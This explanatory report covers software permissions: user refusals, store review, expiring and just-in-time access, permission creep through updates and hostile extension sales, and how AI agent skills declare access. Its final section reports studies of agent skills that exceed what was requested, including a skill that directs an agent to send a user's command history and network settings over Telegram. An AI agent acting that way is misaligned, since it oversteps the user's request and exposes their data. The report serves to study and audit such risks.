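Cao and colleagues measured how often people refused permission requests on their own phones. The 1,719 participants, in ten countries and regions, ran a monitoring app for 30 days between November 2019 and May 2020. They made 36,152 permission decisions and refused 16.7% of the time. They refused 7.1% of requests that the app had explained beforehand and 15.4% of those it hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the permission, the participant and the app.

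That result probably overstates how much explanations help. Many apps explain a request in their own dialog, with buttons such as "Yes" and "Not now". If the user presses "Not now", the app may never trigger Android's prompt, so the refusal isn't counted. Cao and colleagues found 540 such refusals but left them out because only 15% of apps gave explanations. However, the 7.1% figure comes from those same apps.

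| Requests | Number | Refused | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained, counting only Android's prompt | 1,804 | about 128 | 7.1% |
| Explained, adding refusals in the app's own dialog | 2,344 | about 668 | about 28.5% |
| Not explained | – | – | 15.4% |

With these refusals included, people refused explained requests nearly twice as often as unexplained ones. The 28.5% figure is rough because "Not now" may mean later, some of the dialogs came from web pages, and the researchers checked only the English ones. It is therefore unclear whether explanations make people more or less likely to agree. An explanation that leads more people to refuse may also be useful, if they learn from it that an app would use their location for advertising.

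Expectations had a clearer effect. Participants refused 26.9% of the requests they said they hadn't expected and 12.2% of those they said they had. They reported their expectations just after deciding, so some may have adjusted their answers to fit their decisions. But the result is consistent with the reasons they gave, since in 23% of refusals they thought the app shouldn't need the permission.

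People's approval is weak evidence that an app needs its access. For *Exploring decision making with Android’s runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues followed 157 people in the United States for six weeks. Participants granted 84% of permission requests, and immediately afterwards were comfortable with 90% of what they had granted. At the end, the researchers asked how they would feel about particular apps having access to certain data, without mentioning that the apps already had it. Participants were not at all comfortable with 29% of these cases. Some cases involved apps installed before the study, so the two figures don't measure a change of mind. The results still suggest that many people's phones allow access they would object to if someone described it plainly, which is a good argument for having a store review the request as well.

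### Legitimate apps that review blocks

Developers complain that store reviews also remove useful features. *Google will remove unapproved apps that use call log/SMS permissions*, a 2019 article on the Android enthusiast news site XDA Developers, reported that Google's limits would make some features impossible. In another article, XDA Developers called the loss of these features collateral damage and objected that developers now had to prove they needed the permissions. The site accepted that some developers had abused the permissions, but also blamed users who granted them carelessly.

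The rules can also favour established companies. To get an exception for detecting fraudulent text messages, a developer must use evidence such as analyst reports or benchmark tests to show a record of significantly protecting users. A new company can't easily build that record without the access it is applying for.

Apple's fixed list of reasons has a similar problem. A developer pointed out in *Is device fingerprinting allowed for fraud detection purposes?*, a post on Apple's developer forum, that the list had no entry for fraud detection. A company might want to recognise a phone that someone has used to create many fake accounts, but Apple is trying to stop that kind of identification.

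Both companies reply that developers can ask them to change the rules. Bankhead says Google added approved uses after hearing from developers and applied the same criteria to dozens of its own apps. Apple accepts requests for new approved reasons if a function benefits the app's users. These are reasonable safeguards, but an app may have to stay out of the store or drop a feature while its developer waits for an answer.

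The complaints and replies don't show how often review blocks an app that should have passed. Google's 98% figure doesn't show this either, because it includes both apps that lost a useful feature and apps that stopped spying on their users. A store could give a better idea by publishing how many refusals developers appeal, how many it reverses, and how many refused apps return with a narrower permission and the same feature.

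## Access that expires or is granted only when needed

With time limits, an app store reviewer or a cloud auditor doesn't have to judge whether a program needs a permission. The permission ends after a set time or a period of disuse, and anyone who still needs it asks again. This reduces standing access, meaning access held continuously whether or not a task requires it.

People rarely withdraw permissions themselves. In the survey by Tahaei and colleagues, 57.9% of smartphone users had never removed a permission they had granted. Some saw no reason to, and others didn't know how or hadn't thought of it. *I do (not) need that Feature!* (Prange, Knierim and colleagues, 2024) tracked permissions on 132 people's Android phones for two weeks. The average phone had 99 apps, which together held about 280 permissions. When asked about a permission that an app held, participants knew the app had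 it only 49% of the time.

### Android's reset for unused apps

Since Android 11 (2020), Android has withdrawn an app's runtime permissions if nobody uses the app for "a few months". When The Register (2021) asked for the exact period, Google confirmed that it had left it vague so that developers couldn't game the rule. However, settings code published by e Foundation, which develops an Android-based phone system, has a default of 90 days. A user who read the setting from their own phone reported the same number in a blog post titled *Android 12*.

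According to Google's *App hibernation*, an app counts as used when someone opens it or taps its widget or one of its notifications, but not when they dismiss a notification. It also counts as used when another app calls on it, which protects keyboards and password managers. Two apps from one developer could in principle keep each other's permissions from expiring this way.

Some apps are exempt, including those installed in a work profile, those that phone carriers need for their services, and those with no icon on the home screen. The last exemption could protect spyware that hides its icon. Users can exempt other apps, and Google lets developers ask them to. One of Google's examples of an app that might ask is a family safety app that reports relatives' locations in the background.

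Android 12 added hibernation, which also stops an unused app from running in the background and deletes its temporary files. According to the Android Open Source Project, the phone notifies the user, who can delete the app or wake it by opening it. A woken app doesn't get its permissions back until the user grants them again. Someone who opens a ski resort's app once a year will probably have to approve its location access each winter, a minor inconvenience when the phone wrongly treats an app as abandoned.

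Google later extended the reset to Android 6 through 10 through Google Play services, which it can update separately from the operating system. *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices* (Visontay and Jiang, 2021) gave December 2021 as the planned start date. By default, the reset covers only apps built for Android 11 or later, and users have to turn it on for older apps. An app whose developer abandoned it in 2019 will therefore keep its permissions unless the user acts, even though it is more likely than most to have been forgotten and to have unfixed security flaws.

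There is little evidence on the effects. N-Marandi (2021) reported in *What's new in Android Privacy* that Android had reset permissions for 8.5 million apps in 14 days. That figure must count copies on individual phones, since Solanki and colleagues put the number of different Android apps at over 2.5 million. Google didn't say how many permissions these apps lost or how many of them users restored. Solanki and colleagues also mention that some reset permissions reappeared in apps' settings, but don't explain why.

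Prange and colleagues recorded 808 withdrawn permissions on tracked phones running Android 11 or 12. Only 32 of these (4%) belonged to apps that the participant hadn't used during the study, so Android's reset could explain few of them. The 4% may be too low, because the monitoring software skipped apps with no recorded use. Still, it suggests that people who manage their permissions remove many more of them than the reset does.

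Participants and Android's reset also remove different permissions. Participants explained 682 of their removals, and the most common reason, given for 357, was that they didn't need the feature. They removed permissions from apps they used heavily, such as TikTok and YouTube, which don't need the camera if someone only watches videos. Android's reset acts only on unused apps, so an app in daily use keeps the permissions it doesn't use. The delivery drivers' app is opened every morning, so it could keep its access to contacts, calendar and text messages for years. Since Android 13, developers can write code that gives up a permission their app no longer needs, but they have to notice the excess first.

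### One-time permissions

Android 11 also added the choice "Only this time" to requests for location, microphone and camera access. According to Google's *Request runtime permissions*, the app keeps access while it is on the screen and for a short time afterwards. If it starts a foreground service (a task that shows a lasting notification), access continues until that task ends. A navigation app can therefore keep giving directions while the driver reads a message.

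In CommonsWare's *Android R One-Time Permission Expiration Sometimes Kills Alarms, Jobs, More* (2020), a developer put the grace period at less than a minute. The post also reported that expiry cancelled apps' scheduled jobs, but a later correction attributed the cancellations to the programming tool.

A one-time permission suits the drivers' app. A driver could allow the microphone for one accident report, and the app would lose access soon after. Android doesn't offer the same choice for contacts or the calendar, so one-time permission can't limit the marketing library's access to them.

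Chrome began offering "Allow this time" on desktop computers with version 116. According to Google's *One-time permissions in Chrome*, access ends when the user closes or leaves the page, after 16 hours, or after the page has spent five minutes in the background. The five-minute limit doesn't interrupt a video call, because the count starts only when the site stops using the camera or microphone. Firefox 115 already made one-time access the default for location, camera and microphone, and Safari 16 did so for location.

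Chrome reports both temporary and permanent access as "granted", so a website can't tell which one a visitor chose and can't turn away people who chose temporary access. Google expects that more people will try a feature if they can allow it once, and that fewer may grant permanent access. It gives no figures for either effect.

### Browsers that withdraw permissions after disuse

Chrome has automatically removed unused site permissions since 2023, according to Android Authority's *Here's how Chrome is quietly tackling annoying website notification spam* (2026). The feature first covered permissions such as camera and location. In *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome*, Agarwal announced that Chrome would also remove notification permissions, but only if a site sends many notifications and the user hardly engages with the site. A site that sends one flood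 warning a year would keep its permission even if the user never visits.

Agarwal reports that users interact with fewer than 1% of notifications, and that in Google's tests the feature greatly reduced notification overload while total clicks hardly changed. If so, Chrome mostly removed permissions that people didn't value. But Google published no numbers for these tests. *The multi-layered defenses that harden Chrome against abusive notifications* (Buonomo, Li and Davawala, 2026) reports a drop of more than 7 billion notifications a day on Android in 2026. That drop also includes the effects of blocking abusive networks and limiting how fast sites can send notifications, so it doesn't show how much expiry contributed.

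Firefox's version waits much longer, with a default of 13 months without a click or keystroke on the site, according to Mozilla's *Unused Permission Expiry*. So far Mozilla has enabled it only in Nightly, the browser's test edition. Firefox never expires a permission for a site if it has no record of when the user last interacted with that site. If someone allowed a site to use their camera before Firefox began keeping these records and never went back, the site keeps the permission indefinitely. The rule therefore misses some of the longest-forgotten permissions, but it avoids wrongly removing permissions from sites the user visited before the records began.

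### Credentials with an end date

A permanent cloud access key works for anyone who copies it until someone cancels it. Cloud providers therefore encourage programs to use temporary credentials. When a program takes on an AWS role, for example, its credentials last an hour by default and 12 hours at most. The token that GitHub issues to a build job expires when the job ends.

Short-lived credentials help if a copy leaks, for instance into a log file that an attacker reads a week later. They help much less if the attacker controls the program, because the attacker can request new credentials as the program does. They also don't reduce the program's standing access, since a program that is allowed to delete a database and renews its credentials every hour can delete it at any time.

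OAuth has the same limitation. An application's access token often lasts about an hour, but the application may also hold a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user. With a refresh token, an application that was granted access to someone's mailbox can keep reading it for years.

Some platforms also end access after a period of inactivity, but they differ in whether they measure the application's inactivity or the user's. Google cancels a refresh token that an application hasn't used for six months. An application that checks a mailbox every night will never reach that limit, even if the mailbox's owner has forgotten the application. Facebook ends an application's access to a person's data when that person hasn't used the application for 90 days, so forgotten applications lose access. Neither rule recovers data that the application has already copied.

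Users seem to want such limits. In a survey for *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (2021), 59% of participants said that if Google required them to reapprove applications, they would want to do it once a year, and 29% preferred once a month. But 53% agreed that applications should seek approval each time they access the account. An email program that checks for messages every five minutes would then ask for approval 288 times a day. Few participants would probably tolerate that, so the survey is better evidence for yearly reapproval than for constant prompts.

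### Administrator access on request

Just-in-time access is access that a system grants on request for a limited time and then withdraws. Companies use it mostly for administrators, whose roles are powerful but often idle. Microsoft's Entra Privileged Identity Management works like this:

1. The company makes a person eligible for a role, which gives them no access yet.
2. When a task comes up, the person asks to activate the role. The company can require a written reason and a second login factor.
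3. The system approves the request automatically or sends it to an approver.
4. The person holds the role for a limited time, 24 hours at most, and then loses it.
5. A log records who asked, who approved and when the access began and ended.

Google Cloud's Privileged Access Manager follows much the same steps. AWS has published TEAM (temporary elevated access management), an open-source application that adds these steps to its sign-in service, but customers have to install and run it themselves. Parkinson and colleagues note that such products grant extra access automatically, require approval first, or refuse it, depending on the role or its sensitivity.

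The written reasons are useful for more than approval because they can name the job, which ordinary access logs don't record. An auditor can use honest reasons to design a narrower role, but not if the system accepts ones as vague as "admin work."

### Counting permission-hours

One way to measure the gain is to multiply the number of permissions by the hours someone holds them:

```
permission-hours = permissions × hours held
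```

If a role counts as one permission, holding it all year comes to 8,760 permission-hours. Activating it 20 times for two hours comes to 40, a reduction of 99.5%. The result depends heavily on how people use the system:

| Arrangement | Permission-hours a year | Share of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Held all year | 8,760 | 100% |
| Activated 20 times for 2 hours | 40 | 0.5% |
| Activated 20 times for 8 hours | 160 | 1.8% |
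| Activated for 8 hours on each of 230 working days | 1,840 | 21% |

In the last row, the administrator activates the role every morning out of habit, so the access is off at night but effectively standing during working hours. Parkinson and colleagues propose a weighted version for AI agents, in which each minute of extra authority adds a penalty, and more powerful authority adds a larger one.

Permission-hours say little about how much harm an attacker can do in one session. A script can copy passwords or create a new administrator account in seconds, so two hours is ample. What matters more is whether the attacker can reach the role while it is active. Suppose the 20 activations begin at random times, and the attacker can use the role whenever the administrator activates it:

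| What the attacker has | Chance of reaching a standing role | Chance of reaching the just-in-time role |
|---|---|---|
| One moment in the administrator's session | 100% | 0.5% |
| Control of the administrator's laptop for 7 days | 100% | 32% |
| Control of the laptop for 30 days | 100% | 81% |
| Everything needed to activate the role | 100% | 100% |

The middle rows use the formula for rare events from the discussion of observation windows, which gives the chance of at least one activation in T years as 1 − exp(−20T). For a patient attacker, a 99.5% cut in permission-hours can reduce the chance of success by only about a fifth. The last row is the reason to require a second login factor or another person's approval, since a time limit alone doesn't stop someone who can activate the access.

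Expiry also doesn't undo what happened during the session. If the attacker uses the two hours to create an account with permanent access, that account will remain after the original role expires. Alerts for newly granted access are therefore an important part of any just-in-time system.

Another, less obvious risk is that companies may make more people eligible for a role than they would give standing access. If five people held a role all year, they would account for 43,800 permission-hours. If 50 people were eligible instead and each used the role for 40 hours a year, the total would fall to 2,000, but an attacker could start from any of 50 accounts instead of five.

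Vendors say that just-in-time access reduces the damage from stolen accounts. It probably does, especially for brief intrusions, but the public case rests on vendors' claims and inference. A convincing test would compare incidents at similar companies with and without just-in-time access.

### Approval by habit

When access expires, users have to be asked again, which could strengthen the habit of accepting prompts without reading them. *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015) started from this concern, but its study of 36 people didn't measure it. *Websites Need Your Permission Too* (2024) offers some evidence against it. Most of the 25,706 Chrome users who answered its survey gave a rational reason for their decision about a prompt. This isn't conclusive, because people can also give a sensible reason for something they did by habit.

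Asking only once also causes errors. According to *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), remembering a person's first answer gives the wrong result about 15% of the time, because what people want depends on the situation. Apps make so many sensitive requests that this amounts to thousands of errors per user each day. Nobody could answer thousands of prompts, so it makes sense to ask again only when the situation has changed, for example after months of disuse.

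Workplace approvers often know less about the task than the person asking for access. An approver who sees ten routine requests a day has little reason to examine the next one. The phone studies can't show how often approvers grant access without examining the request, because the participants were deciding about their own data. A company can check its own log for approvals given within a few seconds and for approvers who have never refused a request.

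### Delays and slow revocation

Approval takes time, which matters most in an emergency. If an outage costs a shop $1,000 a minute and the approver takes 20 minutes to answer, the wait costs $20,000. For engineers on call, it is usually better to approve requests automatically, require a second login factor and alert a colleague, who can end the session if it looks wrong. The company still needs its break-glass account, because the system that grants temporary access may be down too.

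Access can also outlast its official limit. Many services check a token's signature and expiry time but don't check with the issuer that the person still holds the role. Someone who gets a one-hour token just before a two-hour grant ends may therefore have access for nearly three hours. At worst, the 40 permission-hours in the example become almost 60.

In AWS, removing someone's right to take on a role doesn't end a session they have already started, which can last up to 12 hours. To end the session sooner, an administrator has to add a rule that refuses requests from sessions started before a certain time. In Google Cloud, a policy change usually takes effect within minutes, but it can take longer if the person has access through a group. A company can measure the delay in its own systems by letting a test grant expire while a script keeps trying to use it, and recording the time of the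 first refusal.

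## Permissions that grow through updates and changes of ownership

When someone approves a program, they approve the version that exists that day. A later update can add permissions or use the old ones for something new, and a new owner can take over both the program and the access its users granted. Time limits don't prevent this while the program stays in use. After approval, an auditor still has to watch the manifest, the code, the platform version and who controls the program.

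### How quickly apps add permissions

In their 2012 study, Wei and colleagues also followed 237 popular Android apps through 1,703 versions over at least three years. The apps added permissions 857 times and removed them 183 times. Fewer than 2% of these changes resulted from changes to Android's own list of permissions, so developers chose nearly all of them. Only 16% of the apps kept the same permissions throughout.

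Wei and colleagues ran Stowaway on every version and found that about 20% of the apps became overprivileged as they added permissions, and 12% stopped being overprivileged. These figures are less reliable than the counts of added permissions, because Stowaway's map covered only Android 2.2 and the study ran to 2012.

According to *Who's Watching You Zoom?* (2025), Calciati and Gorla later found the same growth in a larger set of apps. Taylor and Martinovic made the broadest count in *Quantifying Permission-Creep in the Google Play Store* (2016), recording the dangerous permissions of about 1.6 million apps in seven snapshots between October 2014 and June 2016. In an average quarter, 13.2% of updated apps added at least one permission and 7.9% removed at least one. Most apps were not updated in a given quarter, so fewer than 2% of all apps added permissions.

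An app that updates often is more likely to gain permissions over time. If an app updated every quarter and had a 13.2% chance each quarter of adding a permission, the chance of at least one addition in two years would be 1 − 0.868^8, or 68%. The real figure is probably lower because some developers add permissions repeatedly and others never do.

Some of the growth seems to come from developers' confusion, since permission to change the user's calendar was both the most frequently added and the most frequently removed. But confusion alone doesn't explain why free apps and very popular apps were more likely to add permissions.

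### Permissions that Android grants without asking

Android sorts dangerous permissions into groups, such as contacts or text messages, so that it can show fewer prompts. Once a user has granted one permission in a group, Android grants the others without a prompt if the app requests them later. The delivery drivers' app can already read contacts. If an update also requested permission to change them, Android would grant it without asking the drivers who had already let the app read them.

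Calciati and colleagues found apps that abused this. A children's quiz called Good Habit requested access to the list of accounts on the phone. Two days later, its developer released a version that also requested access to contacts, which are in the same permission group. The app sent the whole contact list to a server as soon as it started. A keyboard app with over 100 million installs gained access to the call log in a similar way and contained code to send it to a company server, although that code was hard to trigger. Android 9 later moved the call log to a separate group.

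It is harder to say how common silent growth is. Calciati and colleagues searched 2.9 million app releases and reported that about 17% of apps in one store, ApkPure, had gained a permission this way at least once. In AndroZoo, a research archive, the figure was 7%. But most of the ApkPure apps they counted had asked to read storage they could already write to, which gave them no new access. The 17% includes these requests, while the paper's charts leave them out. Judging by the charts, between 4% and 12% of the ApkPure apps gained new access.

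In *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk*, Akanji, Egele and Stringhini (2026) also report 17%, based on 2.2 million apps with versions from 2013 to 2025. They counted any new permission from a group already in the manifest, so their figure probably includes the same harmless storage requests. For 23% of the apps that gained permissions, the two versions came from different stores and may have been regional variants rather than an update that anyone received.

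The study's yearly counts fall from about 22,000 growing apps in 2016 to between 500 and 2,700 a year from 2022 to 2024. These counts don't add up to the reported total of 381,026, since even 22,000 apps in each of the 13 years would make only 286,000. The fall may still be real, because Google has split some permission groups, but the 17% is a poor estimate of how often apps grow this way today.

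Their test of the mechanism is more convincing. On phones running Android 16, they installed a small app that requested one permission from a group, granted that permission, and then updated the app to request another from the same group. Android granted the second permission without a prompt in all nine groups they tested. The settings screen had a single switch for photos and videos, so a user who had allowed only photos couldn't take back the app's access to videos without also removing its access to photos.

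Google has kept the rule in Android 17. According to Google's *Local network permission*, a user who has already allowed an app to use Bluetooth won't see a prompt when the app asks for access to devices on the local network.

Silently adding permissions is a weak sign of bad intent. Akanji and colleagues classed an app as malware if at least 20 antivirus programs flagged it, and more than 98% of the apps that silently added permissions fell below that threshold. An auditor should treat an added permission as a reason to look at the app, not as evidence against it.

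A bug can also cause Android to skip a prompt. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0020* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in how Android 14 to 16 read permission groups, which could let an app get permissions without the consent dialog.

### Permissions that start working later

An Android app's manifest can request a permission that doesn't exist yet. Android ignores names it doesn't recognise, so the user never sees the request. But the request stays in the manifest and can take effect if a later version of Android defines the permission.

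In *Sleeping Android*, Sellwood and Crampton (2013) called these dormant permissions and tested them on a phone running Android 4.0. Their app requested three permissions that Android 4.1 would introduce, including two for reading and changing the call log. The phone did not ask the user to approve anything during installation. After the system update, the app read the numbers in the call log, added a false entry and listed files in the phone's storage, and Android gave no notice that anything had changed.

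Installing another app can also activate a dormant permission, but with more limits. Android apps can define their own permissions to control which other apps may use their functions. Sellwood and Crampton installed an app that requested such a permission, then the app that defined it. If the permission was classed as dangerous, the settings screen listed it as granted, but Android still blocked the first app from using it. The permission worked when its definition restricted it to apps signed with the same developer's key, so a developer without that key could not gain access this way.

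Runtime prompts should have closed most of the first route for apps built for Android 6 or later. But a dormant permission could still take effect without a new prompt if it belonged to a group the user had already approved. An auditor can look for dormant permissions by comparing the manifest with the list of permissions for the phone's version of Android and investigating any name that isn't on the list.

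Some of those names will be permissions that other apps define. By default, Android grants these to any app that requests them, without a prompt. If a health app protects its records with one, another developer's app can request it and read the records once both are on the phone. Akanji and colleagues found 307 pairs of apps from different developers in which one app's code read the other's data this way. They built test apps for 39 of the pairs, and all 39 retrieved data, such as contacts or login details, without holding any dangerous permission. So an auditor can't determine an app's full access from its manifest without also knowing which other apps are on the phone.

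### New uses for old permissions

An update can make an extension harmful without changing its manifest. For example, an extension that reads every page to block adverts can start recording what its users buy. Chrome prompts users to accept an update that needs more permissions, but shows no such prompt if the permissions stay the same. An auditor who compares the two manifests will find no difference, but comparing the code can show that the new version reads the browsing history or inserts a script when the old one didn't.

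Pantelaios, Nikiforakis and Kapravelos (2020), in *You’ve Changed*, used such differences to find malicious Chrome extensions. They had collected 922,684 versions of 209,653 extensions over six years, far too many to read, so they worked outwards from known cases:

1. Find extensions whose ratings suddenly fell and whose reviews used words such as "spyware" or "hijack".
2. Read the code from before and after the fall. This took two months for about 200 extensions and confirmed 45 as malicious.
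3. For every update in the collection, record which of 55 sensitive functions it added, such as reading cookies or inserting a script into a page.
4. Group updates that added nearly the same functions.
5. Inspect the groups that contain a known malicious extension.

The last step led to 145 more extensions, of which 143 were malicious. The store still offered 64 of them, with about 2.5 million users. Only nine of the 143 had comments from users about suspicious behaviour, so most could not have been found through reviews alone. One PDF converter had more than 800,000 users but only six ratings.

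Pantelaios and colleagues report a false positive rate of 1.4%, meaning that 2 of their 145 warnings were wrong. It is less clear how many malicious extensions they missed. They read 100 extensions from groups without a known malicious member and found nothing wrong. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with up to 3% of the extensions in such groups being malicious, and there were more than 7,000 of these groups.

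The method also finds only updates that resemble a known attack. In *Time Is of the Essence*, Olsson (2026) notes that organised attackers increasingly vary their code, web domains and developer details to avoid such matches. Olsson therefore groups extensions by when they are updated, because one attacker's extensions tend to change together.

Code comparison is also limited when an extension downloads instructions after installation. An auditor can spot the update that adds the download function but can't tell from it what the server will send later.

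### Sales, stolen accounts and patient developers

Attackers can take over a trusted extension by buying it. *Hulk* (2014), a study of malicious Chrome extensions, cited reports of criminals doing this to reach an extension's users through updates.

The best-documented sale is of The Great Suspender, a browser extension with about two million users that suspended idle tabs to save memory. Its maintainer sold it to an unknown buyer in June 2020, according to an XDA Developers article quoted on Slashdot. The buyer then released version 7.1.8 in the Chrome Web Store without publishing its code on GitHub, where the extension's source had been public. According to a warning on GitHub, this version ran code from a remote server, apparently for tracking and fraud.

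Microsoft removed the extension from its Edge browser's store, and the buyer produced a clean version, 7.1.9. But people who had 7.1.8 didn't get the new version automatically and kept running the malicious code. CNCF's *The Great Suspender* (2021), from a foundation that supports open-source software, adds that a clean version offered little reassurance because the same owner could put the code back at any time. On 4 February 2021, Google disabled the extension on users' computers. *Malware in open-source web extensions* (McConnell, 2021) reports that this closed millions of suspended tabs, which were hard to recover.

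Attackers who steal a developer's account can temporarily control an extension without a change of ownership. In 2018, attackers took over the Chrome developer account of Mega, a file-sharing service, and released an update that stole the keys to users' cryptocurrency wallets. In December 2024, an employee of Cyberhaven, a data-security company, followed a phishing email and approved an OAuth application that could publish extensions. The attackers used it to release a malicious version of Cyberhaven's extension, which stayed available for about a day. Red Canary, a security company, cites this case and a compromise of Trust Wallet's extension as reasons to check updates.

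A company should respond differently to a stolen developer account than to a hostile sale. A developer who recovers a stolen account wants to repair the damage, so users can usually return to the extension once a clean version is out. After a hostile sale, the attacker is the rightful owner and writes the next update too, so users have to remove the extension or switch to a copy that someone else maintains.

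Other extensions turn malicious with no known change of control. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* describes one that posed as an assistant from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Its early versions were clean, but version 3.0.1 added malicious code. A related extension stayed in the Chrome Web Store from March to June 2025. Malwarebytes' *“Sleeper” browser extensions woke up as spyware on 4 million devices* reports on extensions that behaved normally for years, until an update made them check a server every hour for new code to run.

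Chrome's permission prompt doesn't warn users when an extension is sold or its developer's account is stolen, because neither event changes the manifest. An auditor can record the developer's name and contact details when approving the extension and check them again at each update. This works for openly recorded sales, but the name may stay the same if a buyer takes over the developer's whole account.

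### What the controls cost

Version pinning keeps a program on a version that someone has checked until they have checked the next one. It gives the most protection and also requires the most work:

| Control | What it stops | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin a reviewed version | Harmful updates that a reviewer would catch | Code the program downloads later | A review of every update, and late security fixes |
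| Delay all updates by a week | Harmful updates that others discover quickly | Those that go unnoticed for months | Every security fix comes a week late |
| Ask for consent to each added permission | Additions that the user refuses | New uses of old permissions | More prompts, and users who stay on old versions |
| Send an alert when a permission is added | Nothing by itself, but someone can react | New uses of old permissions | Someone has to read the alerts |
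| Send an alert when the owner changes | Nothing by itself, but someone can react | Stolen or privately sold accounts | False alarms about honest sales |

Pantelaios and colleagues' data can help in deciding how long to delay updates. Malicious versions stayed online for 99 days on average, but few were close to that average. Some disappeared within a week, while others could last for months. A one-week delay would have avoided the short-lived ones, including the Cyberhaven update. A delay long enough to avoid the rest would leave known security flaws open for months, and attackers can often work out a flaw by reading the fix. It is better to keep the delay short and let urgent fixes through early, once someone has compared the new code with the old.

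A company that pins versions also needs a quick way to replace them. If it had pinned version 7.1.8 of The Great Suspender, it would have kept the hostile code. Pinning should also cover the libraries a program downloads, and the same concern applies to AI agent skills.

Asking users for consent again has worked poorly on Android. Android used to hold back updates that added permissions until the user approved them. Calciati and colleagues note that users either approved without thinking or stayed on an old version. Alerts are less disruptive. Akanji and colleagues built an app that notifies the user when another app gains a permission within an approved group. On one phone with 214 apps, it sent 23 notifications in 96 days, about one every four days. They haven't tested whether people act on the notifications, and a user who objects to the new permission has to revoke the whole group of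 permissions.

Few companies can review every update. Red Canary's customers have a median of 30 different extensions, but some have more than 3,000. A company with that many could pin and review the extensions that can read every site or use cookies, delay updates to the rest by a week, and remove any that nobody uses.

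## What AI agents, tool servers and skills declare and what they use

AI agents have few real permission manifests. The closest equivalent is in agent skills, where authors seem to list too little access more often than too much. A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads and follows. Its main file, SKILL.md, starts with a header in which the author can list tools. This invented header is for a skill that summarises sales figures:

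```
name: weekly-sales
description: Summarises the week's sales from local files
allowed-tools: Read
```

Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, compared these lists with the contents of 6,309 skills from the marketplaces ClawHub and skillsmp. Of the 6,061 skills whose headers they could read, only 770 (13%) listed any tools.

| Listed tools compared with what the skill could do | Skills | Share of the 770 |
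|---|---|---|
| Matched | 166 | 22% |
| Too little | 300 | 39% |
| Too much | 147 | 19% |
| Too little of one kind of access and too much of another | 157 | 20% |

In total, 59% of the lists understated what the skill could do and 39% overstated it.

### A list that grants access without limiting it

Pandey and colleagues attribute the reversal to how the `allowed-tools` field works. Listing a tool there pre-approves it, so the agent can use it without asking the user, but the list doesn't stop the agent from using other tools. If the sales skill contained a script that uploaded the summary to a website, the agent could still run it, though it would normally ask first. Unlike an Android developer, a skill's author may therefore never notice that a tool is missing from the list.

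Evidence from smart homes supports this explanation. SmartThings didn't enforce its apps' declarations either, and some of those apps also used access they hadn't requested. Under-declaration therefore seems to result from a lack of enforcement rather than from anything specific to AI.

Omitting a tool from `allowed-tools` isn't necessarily a mistake. If an author leaves out the tool for running shell commands, the user is still prompted before the skill uses it, which may be safer. The 59% is not an error rate, but it shows that a reviewer can't use the list to find out what a skill can do. The 39% is closer to overprivilege in the usual sense, because these lists remove prompts for tools the skill doesn't appear to need.

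Skill authors most often omitted shell commands and network access, and most often listed file reading unnecessarily. The field for declaring access has no way to list credentials or environment variables, which are settings that often contain passwords. Pandey and colleagues left both out of the comparison because every skill that used them would otherwise have counted as understating its access. About 13% of all skills appeared to access credentials.

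### How reliable the skill figures are

A language model, usually Claude Haiku 4.5, read each skill's files and inferred what the skill could do. It may have counted commands that appear only as examples, or scripts that nothing runs, as capabilities. These errors would make skill authors seem to declare too little and would hide some cases where they declare too much. The researchers checked samples of the scanner's verdicts on malicious skills by hand, but they give no error rate for the inferred capabilities, and the 59% figure depends on those.

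Overlap between tools may also inflate the figure. A shell command can download a file, so an author who lists the shell has arguably covered network access. If the comparison treated shell and network access as separate, it would have counted some of these lists as incomplete.

The researchers also had an agent run nearly every skill once in a sandbox. Half of the skills seemed able to run shell commands, but the logs showed this for only 8%. That figure probably understates what skills can do, because one run exercises few of a skill's features. Of the skills that listed tools, 91 used at least one of the kinds of access in the comparison, and 54 of those used a kind they hadn't listed. That seems to confirm the result, but most of the runs had no control run without the skill. The agent used the shell in every control run that was done, so a shell command in the log may have nothing to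 do with the skill.

On ClawHub, 88% of the lists were too short, compared with 31% on skillsmp, so the overall 59% depends on how many skills came from each marketplace. Pandey and colleagues don't explain the gap. One publisher supplied 266 of the skills, so a few people's habits could noticeably affect the rates. The study excluded the most and least popular skills. Several of the researchers work for Metano Labs, which built the scanner, and no outsider has evaluated the scanner.

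A fairly large error in the scanner might change the exact percentages, but it would not change the basic finding that few authors list tools and that the lists are a poor guide to what skills can do.

They also found that, of 2,871 skills that relied on outside packages or similar components, 2,830 (99%) had at least one that was not pinned to a fixed version. A company that pins the skill itself could still receive new code through a dependency. The 99% is a share of skills, so it includes any skill with nine of its ten dependencies pinned.

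### Excess relative to the user's request

A skill can have broad access and use it properly, so Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, looked for actions that went beyond the user's request. One example is deep-work, a real skill that records periods of concentrated work. When the user asks for a graph of the past seven days, the skill also tells the agent to send the report to someone on Telegram, and to collect network settings and the user's command history for sending.

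Their tool works in four steps:

1. Map the actions in the skill's instructions and scripts, and how they lead to one another.
2. Use a language model to pick out actions that don't clearly fit the skill's description.
3. Write user requests that should trigger each suspicious action.
4. Run the skill on each request with and without the action. A language model judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the task still succeeds without it.

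The tool confirms that an action is over-privileged if the request didn't authorise it or the task didn't need it. The final step resembles the removal test in *Aletheia*, but it can also catch useful actions that the request didn't authorise.

Wu and colleagues ran the tool on 68,312 skills, and it flagged 6,590 (9.6%) for excess access. They checked 300 of these results by hand and estimated that 94% were correct, which would put the rate at about 9%, plus any cases the tool missed.

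Their earlier test of 200 labelled skills suggests a lower rate. The tool caught 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills and wrongly flagged 6 of the 100 others. If those error rates applied to the whole collection, only about 4% of skills would be over-privileged, and more than half of the tool's flags would be wrong. The hand check is more direct evidence, and it counts against both figures. The other 100 skills in the test were probably harder to judge than average, because the researchers had deliberately included different kinds of operations.

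The tool also confirmed excess in 7,033 of the 16,743 requests it generated (42%). It wrote requests only for skills with a suspicious action and designed them to trigger that action, so the result doesn't establish Wu and colleagues' claim that the problem arises often in realistic use. Ordinary users would probably encounter excess much less often.

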